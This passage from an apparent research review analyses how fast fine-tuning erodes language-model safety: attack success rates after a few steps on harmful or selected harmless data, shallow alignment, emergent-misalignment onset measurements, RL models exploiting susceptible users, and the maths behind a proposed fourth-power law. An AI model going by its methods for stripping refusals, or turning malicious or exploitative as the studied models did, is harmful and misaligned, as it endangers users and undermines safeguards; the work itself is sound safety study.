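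An appendix also reports a shorter run on gradient-selected examples. After one epoch in batches of 20 (5 steps), the attack success rate was 48.8%, compared with 54.8% after 25 steps. Five steps were thus enough to reach about nine-tenths of the 25-step rate (own calculation), although the appendix does not report how much these results vary between runs.

Newer models remain vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on 100 randomly chosen school mathematics problems, which took 25 steps under full fine-tuning (own calculation). The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10, slightly below its starting score, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is too strong. As mentioned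 earlier, the Llama model's score rose much further, to 3.70, after training on 100 Alpaca examples. He and colleagues had selected those examples for their effect on Llama-2, a 2023 model, but full fine-tuning on them also raised the Qwen model's score to 3.68.

### A run with tests between the steps

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up with the same first author as the 2023 study, comes closest among these papers to providing a step-by-step curve. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. The attack success rate was 1.5% before training, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Full training runs of about 50 steps ended at 88.9% on average, so nearly all of the increase had occurred by step six.

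This collapse was rapid, but it was not sudden in the sense of a short decline after a long stable period. The rate had already risen clearly by step 2 and was still rising between steps 4 and 6, so any stable period lasted less than two steps and the decline lasted more than two (own calculation). The rate rose fastest in the middle, by 27 percentage points per step, compared with 10 at first and 6 at the end. Some flattening at the end is unavoidable because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

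The same paper reports attack success rates at two points in each fine-tuning run on harmless data. The SQL Create Context dataset teaches the model to turn questions into database queries, and Samsum teaches it to summarise conversations. After 10 steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with SQL Create Context and to 22.1% with Samsum. After more than 600 steps, it was 14.9% and 25.5%, respectively. Between 86% and 90% of the increase therefore came in the first 10 steps, less than 2% of the run (own calculation). Any stable period before the rise lasted fewer than 10 steps.

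The size of those first steps seems to have mattered. When the experimenters repeated the training with a learning-rate warm-up over the first 10 steps, the final attack success rate on the conversation summaries was 3.8%, compared with 23.4% without the warm-up. On the database task, it was 3.3% instead of 15.4%. The models learned their tasks equally well with and without the warm-up.

Training time alone is a difficult way to explain this result. The warm-up removed the equivalent of about five steps from a run of more than 600, or less than 1% of the training time (own calculation), yet it prevented most of the damage. In the idealised gradient flow that Springer and colleagues analyse, a warm-up would only make the model move more slowly along the same path at the start, and the model would still end in nearly the same place. More likely, the first steps without a warm-up were large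 enough to push the model off that path. The optimiser used in these runs, AdamW, may have contributed, because it rescales gradients by their recent size and can therefore take a full-sized step at the start, before it has a reliable estimate of that size.

With the harmful examples, the warm-up barely changed the final rate, which was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without. This is expected if harmful data leads to collapse however closely training follows the path. For harmless data, a rapid loss of safety may be partly a result of the training settings, and a theory that assumes infinitely small steps may not describe it.

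### Why the first tokens matter

The paper attributes the speed of collapse to "shallow" safety alignment, meaning that alignment training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful test requests. The base model, which has had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those requests. When the experimenters forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

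Conversely, alignment did little to make the model stop once it had started a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of such an answer, the aligned model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

The paper's explanation is that alignment training rarely covers such situations. People who write example replies do not begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once almost all of these open with a refusal, training has few chances to correct what follows a harmful opening.

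When a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples, the training signal is strongest at the first few tokens of the answer, where the model is also most easily changed. The training error is a sum over the tokens of the target answer, and the aligned model assigns very low probability to the first few tokens of a compliant answer. For a token with probability p, the error is −log p, and its slope with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. The slope is −0.999 when p is 0.001, close to its limit of −1, but only −0.1 when p is 0.9 (own calculation). The experimenters measured the largest gradients at the first tokens, where the output probabilities also changed most within a few steps.

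With harmful data, the push toward a compliant opening is close to its maximum from the first step, so the refusal margin should start falling at once. The attack success rate may lag a little behind the margin.

To test the explanation, the experimenters changed the training objective to penalise departures from the original token probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training and 86.2% when the penalty was weak for every token. This is good evidence that, for harmful data, changes in the probabilities of the first few tokens cause much of the collapse.

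The evidence for harmless data is more mixed. The paper suggests that alignment also makes models very confident about friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Many datasets go straight to the answer, which produces large gradients at the first tokens and may disturb the refusals. The list experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation, since a list starts with "1." rather than a sentence. But the penalty without a warm-up left the attack success rate on the conversation summaries at 23.1%, almost the same as with ordinary training, while the warm-up alone lowered it to 3.8%. On the database task, the penalty alone was enough.

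Further training can make alignment less shallow. The experimenters trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Supplying five harmful tokens then produced harmful content in only 2.8% of cases. The model also kept more of its refusals when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from presenting the alignment data in stages. Averaged over three models, this method's suppression of unsafe answers' tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard direct preference optimisation. The paper links this to better resistance against supplied openings, but the 55.2% result indicates that such resistance does not guarantee much protection against harmful fine-tuning.

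### Variation between runs and the timing of the tests

Training runs with identical settings can have quite different outcomes. He and colleagues trained with five random seeds and reported the standard deviation, a measure of how far the runs typically lie from their average. It was 17.4 percentage points around an average of 53.3% for the gradient-selected Dolly examples, and 17.5 points around an average of 41.0% for 100 randomly chosen mathematics problems. Generating new replies from the same trained model changed the results by only about 2%, so most of the spread came from training.

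Results varied much less between runs where the damage was greatest. The standard deviation was 2.0 points for the Alpaca selection that reached 71.0%, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports 1.2 points over three runs for the harmful examples that reached 88.9%. One possible reason is that safety declines along a similar steep curve in every run but starts to decline at different times, so a test at a fixed step measures some runs partway through the decline. Another is that each run levels off at a different point. A test at the end of training cannot distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications for monitoring.

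The table shows when the experimenters tested Llama-2-7B-Chat. We calculated the training times in units of 0.00001, assuming a constant learning rate.

| Source | Training data | Steps before each test | Training time | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 10 harmful examples | 5 | 25 | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | 100 harmful examples | 50 | 250 | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | 10 new-identity examples | 3, 5, 10 (different training lengths) | 15, 25, 50 | 54.2%, 72.1%, 68.2% |
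| Qi and colleagues | Alpaca | about 400 | about 800 | 16.1% |
| He and colleagues | 100 selected harmless examples | 5, 25 (different training lengths) | 25, 125 | 48.8%, 54.8% |
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | 100 harmful examples | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 8, 12 | 22.4%, 76.4%, 87.9% |
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | Conversation summaries | 10, over 600 | 20, over 1,200 | 22.1%, 25.5% |

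Only the run tested at steps 2, 4 and 6 was measured several times during the decline. The other runs show that the damage had happened by a certain step, which is enough to call it rapid if that step came early, but not enough to determine the shape of the decline. For example, 50.0% at step 5 is consistent with a straight line, a fourth-power curve or a sharp threshold.

The results do not fall on a common curve when plotted against training time either. Training on 100 harmful examples produced 87.9% at a training time of 12, while training on 10 produced only 50.0% at 25. The larger dataset was more varied, and its batches of 64 probably gave a steadier direction at each step. The tests also differed, with greedy decoding for the model trained on 10 examples and sampling for the other. Combining figures from different papers into one curve would mix these effects with the effect of training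 time.

### How the findings are cited in support of the quartic law

Springer and colleagues cite these results as evidence for the pattern their theory is meant to explain. They credit He and colleagues with showing that refusals in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo drop sharply "within five gradient steps" when the models train briefly on ordinary instruction data. But He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 only as a judge, and it was Qi and colleagues who fine-tuned it. The remark about five steps also comes from Qi and colleagues, who were describing training on harmful examples.

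The five-step figure has some support in the appendix of He and colleagues, where 5 steps on harmless data led to an attack success rate of 48.8%. But those examples were selected because they were likely to damage safety. The 13.0% rate after 25 steps on random Alpaca examples is a better guide to what an ordinary user might see.

Springer and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, along with a study of emergent misalignment, as reports of models that stay stable for several steps and then fail rapidly. The main results of Qi and colleagues give training length in epochs. Their closest match to this pattern is GPT-3.5 Turbo's slow start in the new-identity attack, but the number of steps is unknown. It is known for Llama-2, which had lost more than half its refusals by the third step of the same attack.

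The theory of Springer and colleagues makes different predictions for different kinds of data. It predicts that if the first gradient points substantially into the directions on which safety depends, damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time. Damage grows with the fourth power of training time when the first gradient almost entirely avoids those directions. Training on harmful answers almost certainly belongs to the first case, so a collapse after five steps on such data is not evidence for a fourth-power law.

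The harmless examples that He and colleagues selected by gradient are also doubtful evidence, because the selection favoured gradients similar to those of harmful data. But the similarity was weak. List examples scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Random examples averaged −0.04, so a small first step on them should make harmful answers slightly less likely. Yet after 25 steps on random Alpaca examples, the model complied with 13.0% of harmful requests.

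Something must therefore have changed direction after the start. The path could have bent as Springer and colleagues describe, and their law is most likely to hold on ordinary harmless data. Oversized first steps could also be the cause, as the warm-up experiment suggests. Tests during the first ten steps, with and without a warm-up, would help to separate these explanations, but the earliest test on ordinary harmless data in these papers came at step 10, after most of the damage was done.

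## Studies that tested the model at checkpoints during training

Most published runs that were tested regularly during training concern emergent misalignment, and a model can become emergently misaligned while keeping nearly all its refusals. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it scored 77.0% on their alignment benchmark, compared with 90.4% after training on secure code. It still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code version. *An Emergent Mirage* also found no strong signal on StrongREJECT. The point at which misalignment appears in such a run may therefore not show when refusals decline.

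### A turn in the weights and a change in the answers

The claim that emergent misalignment begins with a phase transition comes mainly from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner and colleagues (2025). They reduced the fine-tuning to a single rank-1 LoRA adapter and still produced emergent misalignment. In a rank-1 adapter, the LoRA matrices A and B are vectors. A determines which pattern in a layer's input the adapter responds to, and B is the direction in which the adapter shifts the layer's output. Everything the model learns during fine-tuning must act through that one direction, so an experimenter can track how the direction changes from step to step.

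Turner and colleagues saw a peak in the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient of the training error. For plain gradient descent with very small steps, such a peak has a precise meaning. If L is the training error and t is training time,

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²,

so the norm is highest when the model is learning its training data fastest. A peak is direct evidence of fast learning on the training task but only indirect evidence about the model's answers to other questions.

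They also saw the learned direction turn. To measure a turn at step t, they took the adapter's vector v at that step, five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed

c(t) = cos( v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t) ).

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0 and a full reversal gives +1. Random wandering also gives values around 0, because successive movements are unrelated. *An Emergent Mirage*, which uses the same measure, therefore leaves out steps at which the vector hardly moved.

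A turn of this kind is a mechanistic transition, meaning a change in what the model has learned. Turner and colleagues linked it to a behavioural transition, which is a sharp rise in misaligned answers. The two could happen at different times, for instance if the adapter already points in a harmful direction but is still too weak to change any answer.

*An Emergent Mirage* did not reproduce that link. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. The gradient norm had no clear peak except one near step 200, which the paper dismisses as spurious. It did jump near steps 700 and 1,400, when the data changed. The equation above predicts such jumps, because new data make the training error steep again whether or not safety changes. The learned direction also turned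 near step 200 in the first phase. In the later phases it swung back and forth, both when the model was becoming more aligned and when it was becoming less aligned. The share of misaligned answers, however, had risen sharply soon after the risky training began.

This is fairly good evidence that the turn is not a general marker of misalignment. However, the paper compares the turn in a rank-1 run with misalignment scores from a rank-32 run that had half the learning rate, so step 200 is not the same amount of training in both. The behavioural tests could detect a rise in misalignment, but they were too coarse to show whether it was gradual or sudden. The experimenters saved the weights every 5 steps but tested only every 25th checkpoint, which leaves gaps of at least 25 steps and possibly 125. Each test used 50 answers to each of eight questions, and the paper doesn't report the number of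 seeds.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the transition by comparing the distribution of the model's answers at different points in training to find where it changed fastest. They also used order parameters, a term from physics for numbers that sit near one value before a transition and near another after it, as magnetisation does when a magnet cools. They obtained these numbers by having a judge model answer plain-English questions about each reply. They found that behaviour shifted after the gradient norm peaked, which makes sense if the peak reflects learning of the training task.

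According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch also found that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. If so, a method that locates the fastest change in the outputs as a whole will mostly detect a change of style. It could show a sharp transition in a run where alignment declined slowly, or miss a sharp loss of alignment in a run where style changed gradually.

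Order parameters can also create jumps. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models to prefer a word over its near-synonym, a task unrelated to safety, and measured an order parameter after every gradient step. They found sharp jumps but traced them to the final conversion of the model's scores into probabilities.

### How a significance test sets the onset date

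Schreiber and Goldstein provide the largest set of onset dates. They trained 12 open models, most of them with two random seeds, and made 23 comparisons between an insecure-code version and its secure-code counterpart. Seven comparisons ended with a significant gap on a benchmark scored from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a gap with both seeds, and three other models showed a gap with only one. The table also gives the onset dates for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

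| Model and seed | Last safe step, alignment | Insecure-code task learned by then | Last safe step, truthfulness | Final alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 8 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B, 100 | 24 | 96.6% | no significant damage | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B, 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 | 1.21 |
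| Qwen3-30B-Base, 200 | 32 | 100.0% | no significant damage | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 32 | 2.06 |

The paper gives the test spacing as 5 steps, but every alignment date in the table is a multiple of 4. The larger problem is that the paper counts a checkpoint as "safe" if the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions is not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05). Significance depends on the noise in the scores and the number of answers, as well as on how misaligned the model is.

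At the final checkpoint, a model with a large gap did not always count as misaligned, because the gap also had to be statistically significant. Qwen3-30B-Base with seed 200 ended with a gap of 1.00 and counted as misaligned. Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 ended with a gap of 0.99 but did not count as misaligned, because its p-value was 0.051. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 did not count either, although its gap of 1.34 was larger than both. Judging by the p-values, its gap would have had to reach about 2.1 to be significant, whereas 0.6 or less was enough for Qwen3-235B with the same seed (own calculation). Each model wrote 720 completions, but Schreiber and Goldstein excluded those that consisted of code, which may have left some models with far fewer usable answers than others.

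A noisy test makes the onset appear later than it is. Suppose the gap grows in a straight line from the first step and reaches 3.06 at step 40, as it did at the end of the first run in the table. A test that can detect a gap of 0.3 will find the damage at about step 4, but if the test needs a gap of 2, the model will appear safe until about step 26. This effect probably contributed to the late date for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The p-value for its final gap implies that the test could not detect the gap until it had reached about three-quarters of its final size (own calculation).

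Two other choices affect the dates. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training and took the latest checkpoint without a significant difference. One noisy result late in a run can therefore make the date later, even if earlier checkpoints had already shown a significant difference. They also compared each model with its secure-code twin rather than with its own starting point. If both versions lose alignment at the same rate for a while, the gap between them stays at zero, so the comparison does not show when the model's behaviour first got worse.

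The steep decline in DeepSeek-V3.1 is harder to dismiss, because its last safe step was 8 with both seeds and its final gaps were the largest in the study. But the decline could have lasted up to 32 steps, four times as long as the stable period before it. The phrase "degrades sharply" describes how the plotted curve looks. In the runs that stayed safe until step 28 or later, the decline takes up at most the last 12 steps, but training may have stopped partway through it.

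Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as "late", which is more accurate for task progress than for training time. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last safe checkpoint, but that checkpoint came at step 21 of 40 on average, and at step 8 in DeepSeek-V3.1 (own calculation). A model learns most of such a task in the first few steps, so a curve plotted against task progress compresses most of the run into its last few per cent, and any damage in that part of the run will look sudden.

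In their original report, Betley and colleagues plotted the probability of misaligned answers against training steps. They compared the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and only much later performs well on new ones. The analogy describes a delay but gives little indication of how fast the later change is.

### Malicious answers after about 15 steps

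In a workshop study, *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a much smaller model than Schreiber and Goldstein did, and tested it more often, every two steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA in six runs, using correct, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 for malice and, separately, for hallucination (invented facts). They averaged the score over its 20 most probable values, which gives a finer measure than counting the answers below a cut-off.

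In the medical runs, the malice score stayed near zero until steps 14 to 16. By step 20 it was 31 with the mildly misaligned data and 47 with the strongly misaligned data. Hallucination rose from step 2. The runs on correct data stayed near zero throughout.

This is the strongest evidence for a sudden onset in any of these studies. The rise to 31 or 47 took 4 to 6 steps, a quarter to two-fifths as long as the stable period before it (own calculation). But Park and colleagues put the peak of about 40 between the 15th and 40th checkpoints, or steps 30 to 80. If the rise lasted until then, it took between one and five times as long as the stable period. Since the scores at step 20 were already close to that peak, 4 to 6 steps better describes how long most of the rise took. *Emergent Misalignment* concludes in its abstract that misalignment "evolves gradually", which fits these numbers poorly.

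Hallucination rose early, so the weights had evidently changed enough by step 2 to affect some answers. This helps to rule out one explanation for the delay, that the learning rate started so low that the weights hardly moved for 14 steps. The malice score may still have missed early changes, because it is based on finished replies and not on the probabilities behind them.

Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning that precedes malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints. By this report's calculation, their onset dates give a lead of only 6 or 7 checkpoints, or 12 to 14 steps. The warning was also a false alarm in the mathematical runs, where hallucination scores passed 60 but malice never exceeded 0.75 on the same scale. Park and colleagues report only one run for each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that onset can shift considerably when only the seed changes.

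### Time courses for harmful requests

Studies that follow refusals over longer runs test less often or measure something other than refusals between the start and end of training. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, trained a model on only harmless data. The attack success rate rose from 4.5% to 14% with medical data and to 81% with financial data. The paper then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to locate the change in the model's internal activations. CKA compares how two versions of a layer arrange the same inputs, and a score of 1 means the arrangement is the same.

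The internal change was concentrated in a few layers and "front-loaded within 50–250 steps". It was also very small, with an average CKA above 0.988, and the paper concludes that the failure lies in the outputs rather than the internal representations. If that is right, the timing of the internal change is poor evidence of when refusals failed. CKA barely changed while the attack success rate rose by more than 76 percentage points, so it does not track whatever determines whether the model refuses or complies. Still, the early timing of the internal change is consistent with the runs on harmless data described earlier, in which most of the damage came within 10 steps.

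In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness directly at 21 checkpoints while training four open models on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. They trained an undefended version of each model and six versions that each had a different defence against harmful fine-tuning. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs, one for each combination of model, defence and learning rate. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1.

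The tests were about 1,300 examples apart (own calculation). An undefended model can lose most of its refusals after fewer than 400 examples, as in the run tested at steps 2, 4 and 6, so its whole collapse could fall before the second test. The spacing suits the defended models better, because the defences are designed to slow the attack. Several are designed to place the model on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful-training error, where each step makes little progress until the model reaches a steeper part. The shape of the error surface, not the measure, would then delay the onset. Zloczower and colleagues found that the defences mostly delayed the harm, but they present the flat stretch as one possible mechanism and did not establish it for every method.

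### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies target answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the two at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad advice or insecure code, misalignment grew from zero as training went on. Supervised fine-tuning produced misalignment in far fewer steps, probably partly because a target answer carries much more information than a single reward. The models became incoherent late in reinforcement learning, which makes that part of the curve hard to use. Wang and colleagues therefore reported results from the last checkpoint with acceptably few incoherent answers, rather than from the end of training.

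*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows the clearest delay under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained 11 open models with simulated users, half of whom were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to pleasing but harmful advice. In one setting, the model acted as a life coach to users tempted by things such as drugs. The researchers scored how far each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour and tracked the difference in scores between answers to susceptible users and answers to the others. Training lasted 300 steps, with three random seeds.

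In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, the difference did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above the level of the two smaller versions. The reported curves average over 10 steps, which can make a sudden rise look more gradual, so the actual rise was probably at least as steep as it looks. The paper does not report how many steps the rise took. The other Qwen1.5 models did not follow this pattern, and the largest ones exploited susceptible users much less throughout.

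Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training suppressed harmful answers until it no longer could. The training method could explain this. The model writes five answers to each request, and training favours those that score higher than the rest. If 1% of its answers are harmful, only about 5% of these groups contain at least one, so training can rarely reward a harmful answer. At 20%, the share of groups rises to 67% (own calculation). Each rewarded harmful answer makes others more likely, so harmful answers increase slowly while they are rare and then faster.

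That account does not apply to supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, where every step trains the model towards the target text, however low a probability the model gives it. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the protection depends on the model learning from its own answers. A long stable period under reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that supervised training has one too.

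### Why the onset dates differ

The table sets out the runs with usable dates. "Width" is the time from the onset to the end of the decline.

| Source and run | Test spacing | Measure | Onset | Width | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Emergent Mirage*, financial advice | at least 25 steps | Share of misaligned answers | Soon after training began | Not given | Not given |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code | 4 or 5 steps | Gap in average score | After step 8 | Up to 32 steps | 2 |
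| Schreiber and Goldstein, other affected models | 4 or 5 steps | Gap in average score | After steps 12 to 36 | Unclear, as the run ended | 2 |
| Park and colleagues, medical data | 2 steps | Average malice score | Steps 14 to 16 | Mostly within 6 steps | Not given |
| Park and colleagues, mathematical data | 2 steps | Average malice score | Steps 160 to 186 | Score never above 0.75 of 100 | Not given |
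| Eshuijs and colleagues, Qwen1.5-4B | 1 step, averaged over 10 | Gap in harmful encouragement | About step 150 | Not given | 3 |

Some of the differences depend on whether training is counted in steps or examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on 128 examples per step, or about 1,000 by step 8. The medical runs by Park and colleagues used about 18 per step if they made a single pass through the data, so onset came after roughly 250 to 280 examples (own calculation). The larger model changed after fewer steps but more examples than the smaller one. Training time would be a better unit than either, but the learning rates differ between studies, and Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate one for each model.

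The training data have the strongest documented effect on timing. Two of the studies varied the data while keeping the models the same. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task instead of 93%. They attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and benchmark questions about safety and harm. The contrast Park and colleagues found between medicine and mathematics also suggests that the data affect timing. But the mathematics onset at steps 160 to 186 should not count as a late collapse, because malice remained almost absent.

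The kind of data may also explain why studies disagree about whether misalignment keeps pace with learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on various narrow datasets and mostly found that misalignment rose smoothly, as a logarithmic function, as training error fell. They then trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None gave a markedly better-aligned model at the same training error. If misalignment depends smoothly on training error, it can rise suddenly over training steps only when training error falls suddenly. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code do not fit this, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning before the gap appeared. Their medical results fit much better, because misalignment appeared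 as the model learned the task.

Different measures can place the onset of damage most of a run apart, even within the same run. In DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the last safe step was 3 for truthfulness and 36 for alignment. In Qwen3-235B with the same seed, alignment failed first, with a last safe step of 12, compared with 36 for truthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer to the training task degrade first, and they place truthfulness closer to insecure code than general alignment. However, of the five runs with damage on both measures, alignment failed first in three, truthfulness failed first in one, and the two tied in the other. Noise in the tests may account for part of this inconsistency.

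More sensitive measures generally detect change earlier. Nadaf's log-probability margin changed at the first training step, while the share of misaligned answers stayed low even in the finished models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the share of incorrect training data instead of the training time. An internal feature that they associate with toxic characters responded when only 5% of the data was incorrect, and it sometimes predicted misalignment before the sampled answers showed any. A more sensitive test would therefore probably shorten or eliminate some of the reported delays.

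Model size is a weaker explanation for the timing of onset. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models ended with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. A larger gap becomes significant sooner, so size could make the measured onset earlier without changing the shape of the curve. But DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base both have 671 billion parameters, and their last safe steps were 8 and 36. The base model lacks the other's later training as an assistant, so it had a different starting point and noisier scores. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, changed within 16 steps when Park and colleagues trained it on medical data.

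## The argument for a fourth-power law, premise by premise

The published runs contain too few early tests to settle the shape of the decline, so the case for a fourth-power law rests mainly on theory. Springer and colleagues at Princeton University combine two claims. First, moving the weights in certain sensitive directions reduces safety in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Second, fine-tuning on unrelated data slowly moves the weights in those directions, by a distance that grows as the square of training time. If both claims hold, the loss of safety grows as the fourth power of training time.

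### Safety loss and the Fisher matrix

The theory divides alignment into skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers. Each skill has a reference distribution D of requests x and ideal replies y. The model's utility for the skill is the average log-probability it assigns to those replies,

u(θ) = E[log π(y|x; θ)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

and the safety loss is the amount by which u falls from its value at the original weights θ₀. If the original model already reproduces D exactly, this loss equals the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, averaged over the requests.

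The assumption of an exact match matters because, if a model falls short of the ideal, some small weight changes would improve it, and the loss can then rise or fall in direct proportion to the size of the change. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker-looking inequality, but the inequality fails whenever a small step could improve the skill, so the original model must still be at an optimum (own calculation). A simpler fix is to define the loss as the KL divergence from the start, but the divergence counts every change as damage, including improvements. The divergence is 0.0019 if the probability of refusing rises from 99% to 99.5%, and 0.0031 if it falls from 99% to 98% (own calculation).

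The KL divergence is zero at θ₀ and never negative, so θ₀ is the bottom of a valley and the slope there is zero. For a small weight change Δθ, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, with F = E[∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the safety-relevant requests and the original model's own replies to them. For a small change in weights Δθ, ΔθᵀFΔθ is approximately the mean squared change in the log-probability of a reply. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a small move in that direction changes the probabilities of the replies.

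If a model has only two possible replies and one adjustable number, the refusal margin, its Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. This number is 0.0099 at p = 99% and 0.25 at p = 50%, so the same change in the margin has far less effect on a model that almost always refuses than on one that refuses half the time (own calculation).

### Three conditions on the model and the data

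Springer and colleagues call their premises the alignment instability condition. The first, low-rank sensitivity, is that the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. A small set of directions, the sensitive subspace M, therefore accounts for nearly all the damage a small weight change can do.

The next premise is initial orthogonality. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ₀, and let P be the projection onto M. The premise states that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first movement almost entirely avoids M. This is plausible in high dimensions because a random direction among n weights has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in M. For 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is about one part in three million (own calculation). Springer and colleagues argue that a baseline of random updates predicts a decline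 proportional to training time, but in their formula the baseline loss grows as the square of the distance moved.

Curvature coupling is the premise that produces the drift. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The condition is

‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ,

where γ is a positive number and F^(1/2) weights each direction by its effect on safety. The vector Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², so it points towards weights at which the fine-tuning loss is steeper. Coupling therefore exists when changing the safety-relevant weights would make the new task faster to learn (own calculation).

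### How the fourth power arises

In the idealised gradient flow, the weights follow dθ/dt = −g(θ). Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of Hg, so early in training

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³.

If g has no component in M, the first term contributes nothing there, and the remaining drift in M grows as t². The size of this drift, weighted by F^(1/2), is at least γt²/2, apart from higher-order terms. The safety loss is half the square of the weighted drift, so to leading order it is at least γ²t⁴/8.

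A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let w be a task weight and s a safety weight, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −w − kws. Increasing w lowers the loss, and for positive k it lowers it faster when s is also positive. Gradient flow gives

dw/dt = 1 + ks and ds/dt = kw.

At the start ds/dt is zero, so the first movement does not affect safety. As w grows, it begins to change s. The solution is s = (cosh(kt) − 1)/k, which is approximately kt²/2 for small t. If the safety loss is λs²/2, it is therefore approximately λk²t⁴/8 at first. At kt = 1 the exact loss is 18% above this approximation, and the exact loss later grows exponentially (own calculation).

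The example also exposes a slip in the paper. The main text states the law as λγ²t⁴, but the appendix proves a bound proportional to γ²t⁴. In the example, γ = k√λ already contains λ, so the appendix has the right form and the main text counts λ twice (own calculation).

Data that affects safety from the first step, the case in which the loss grows as t², adds a term −cs to the toy loss, which gives s ≈ ct + kt²/2. The linear part is larger until t = 2c/k, and the quadratic part is larger afterwards. With k = 1 and c = 0.05, the change comes at t = 0.1 (own calculation). A small first-order push therefore only delays the fourth-power growth, though the approximation may stop holding before that growth begins.

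### A lower bound with a gap in its proof

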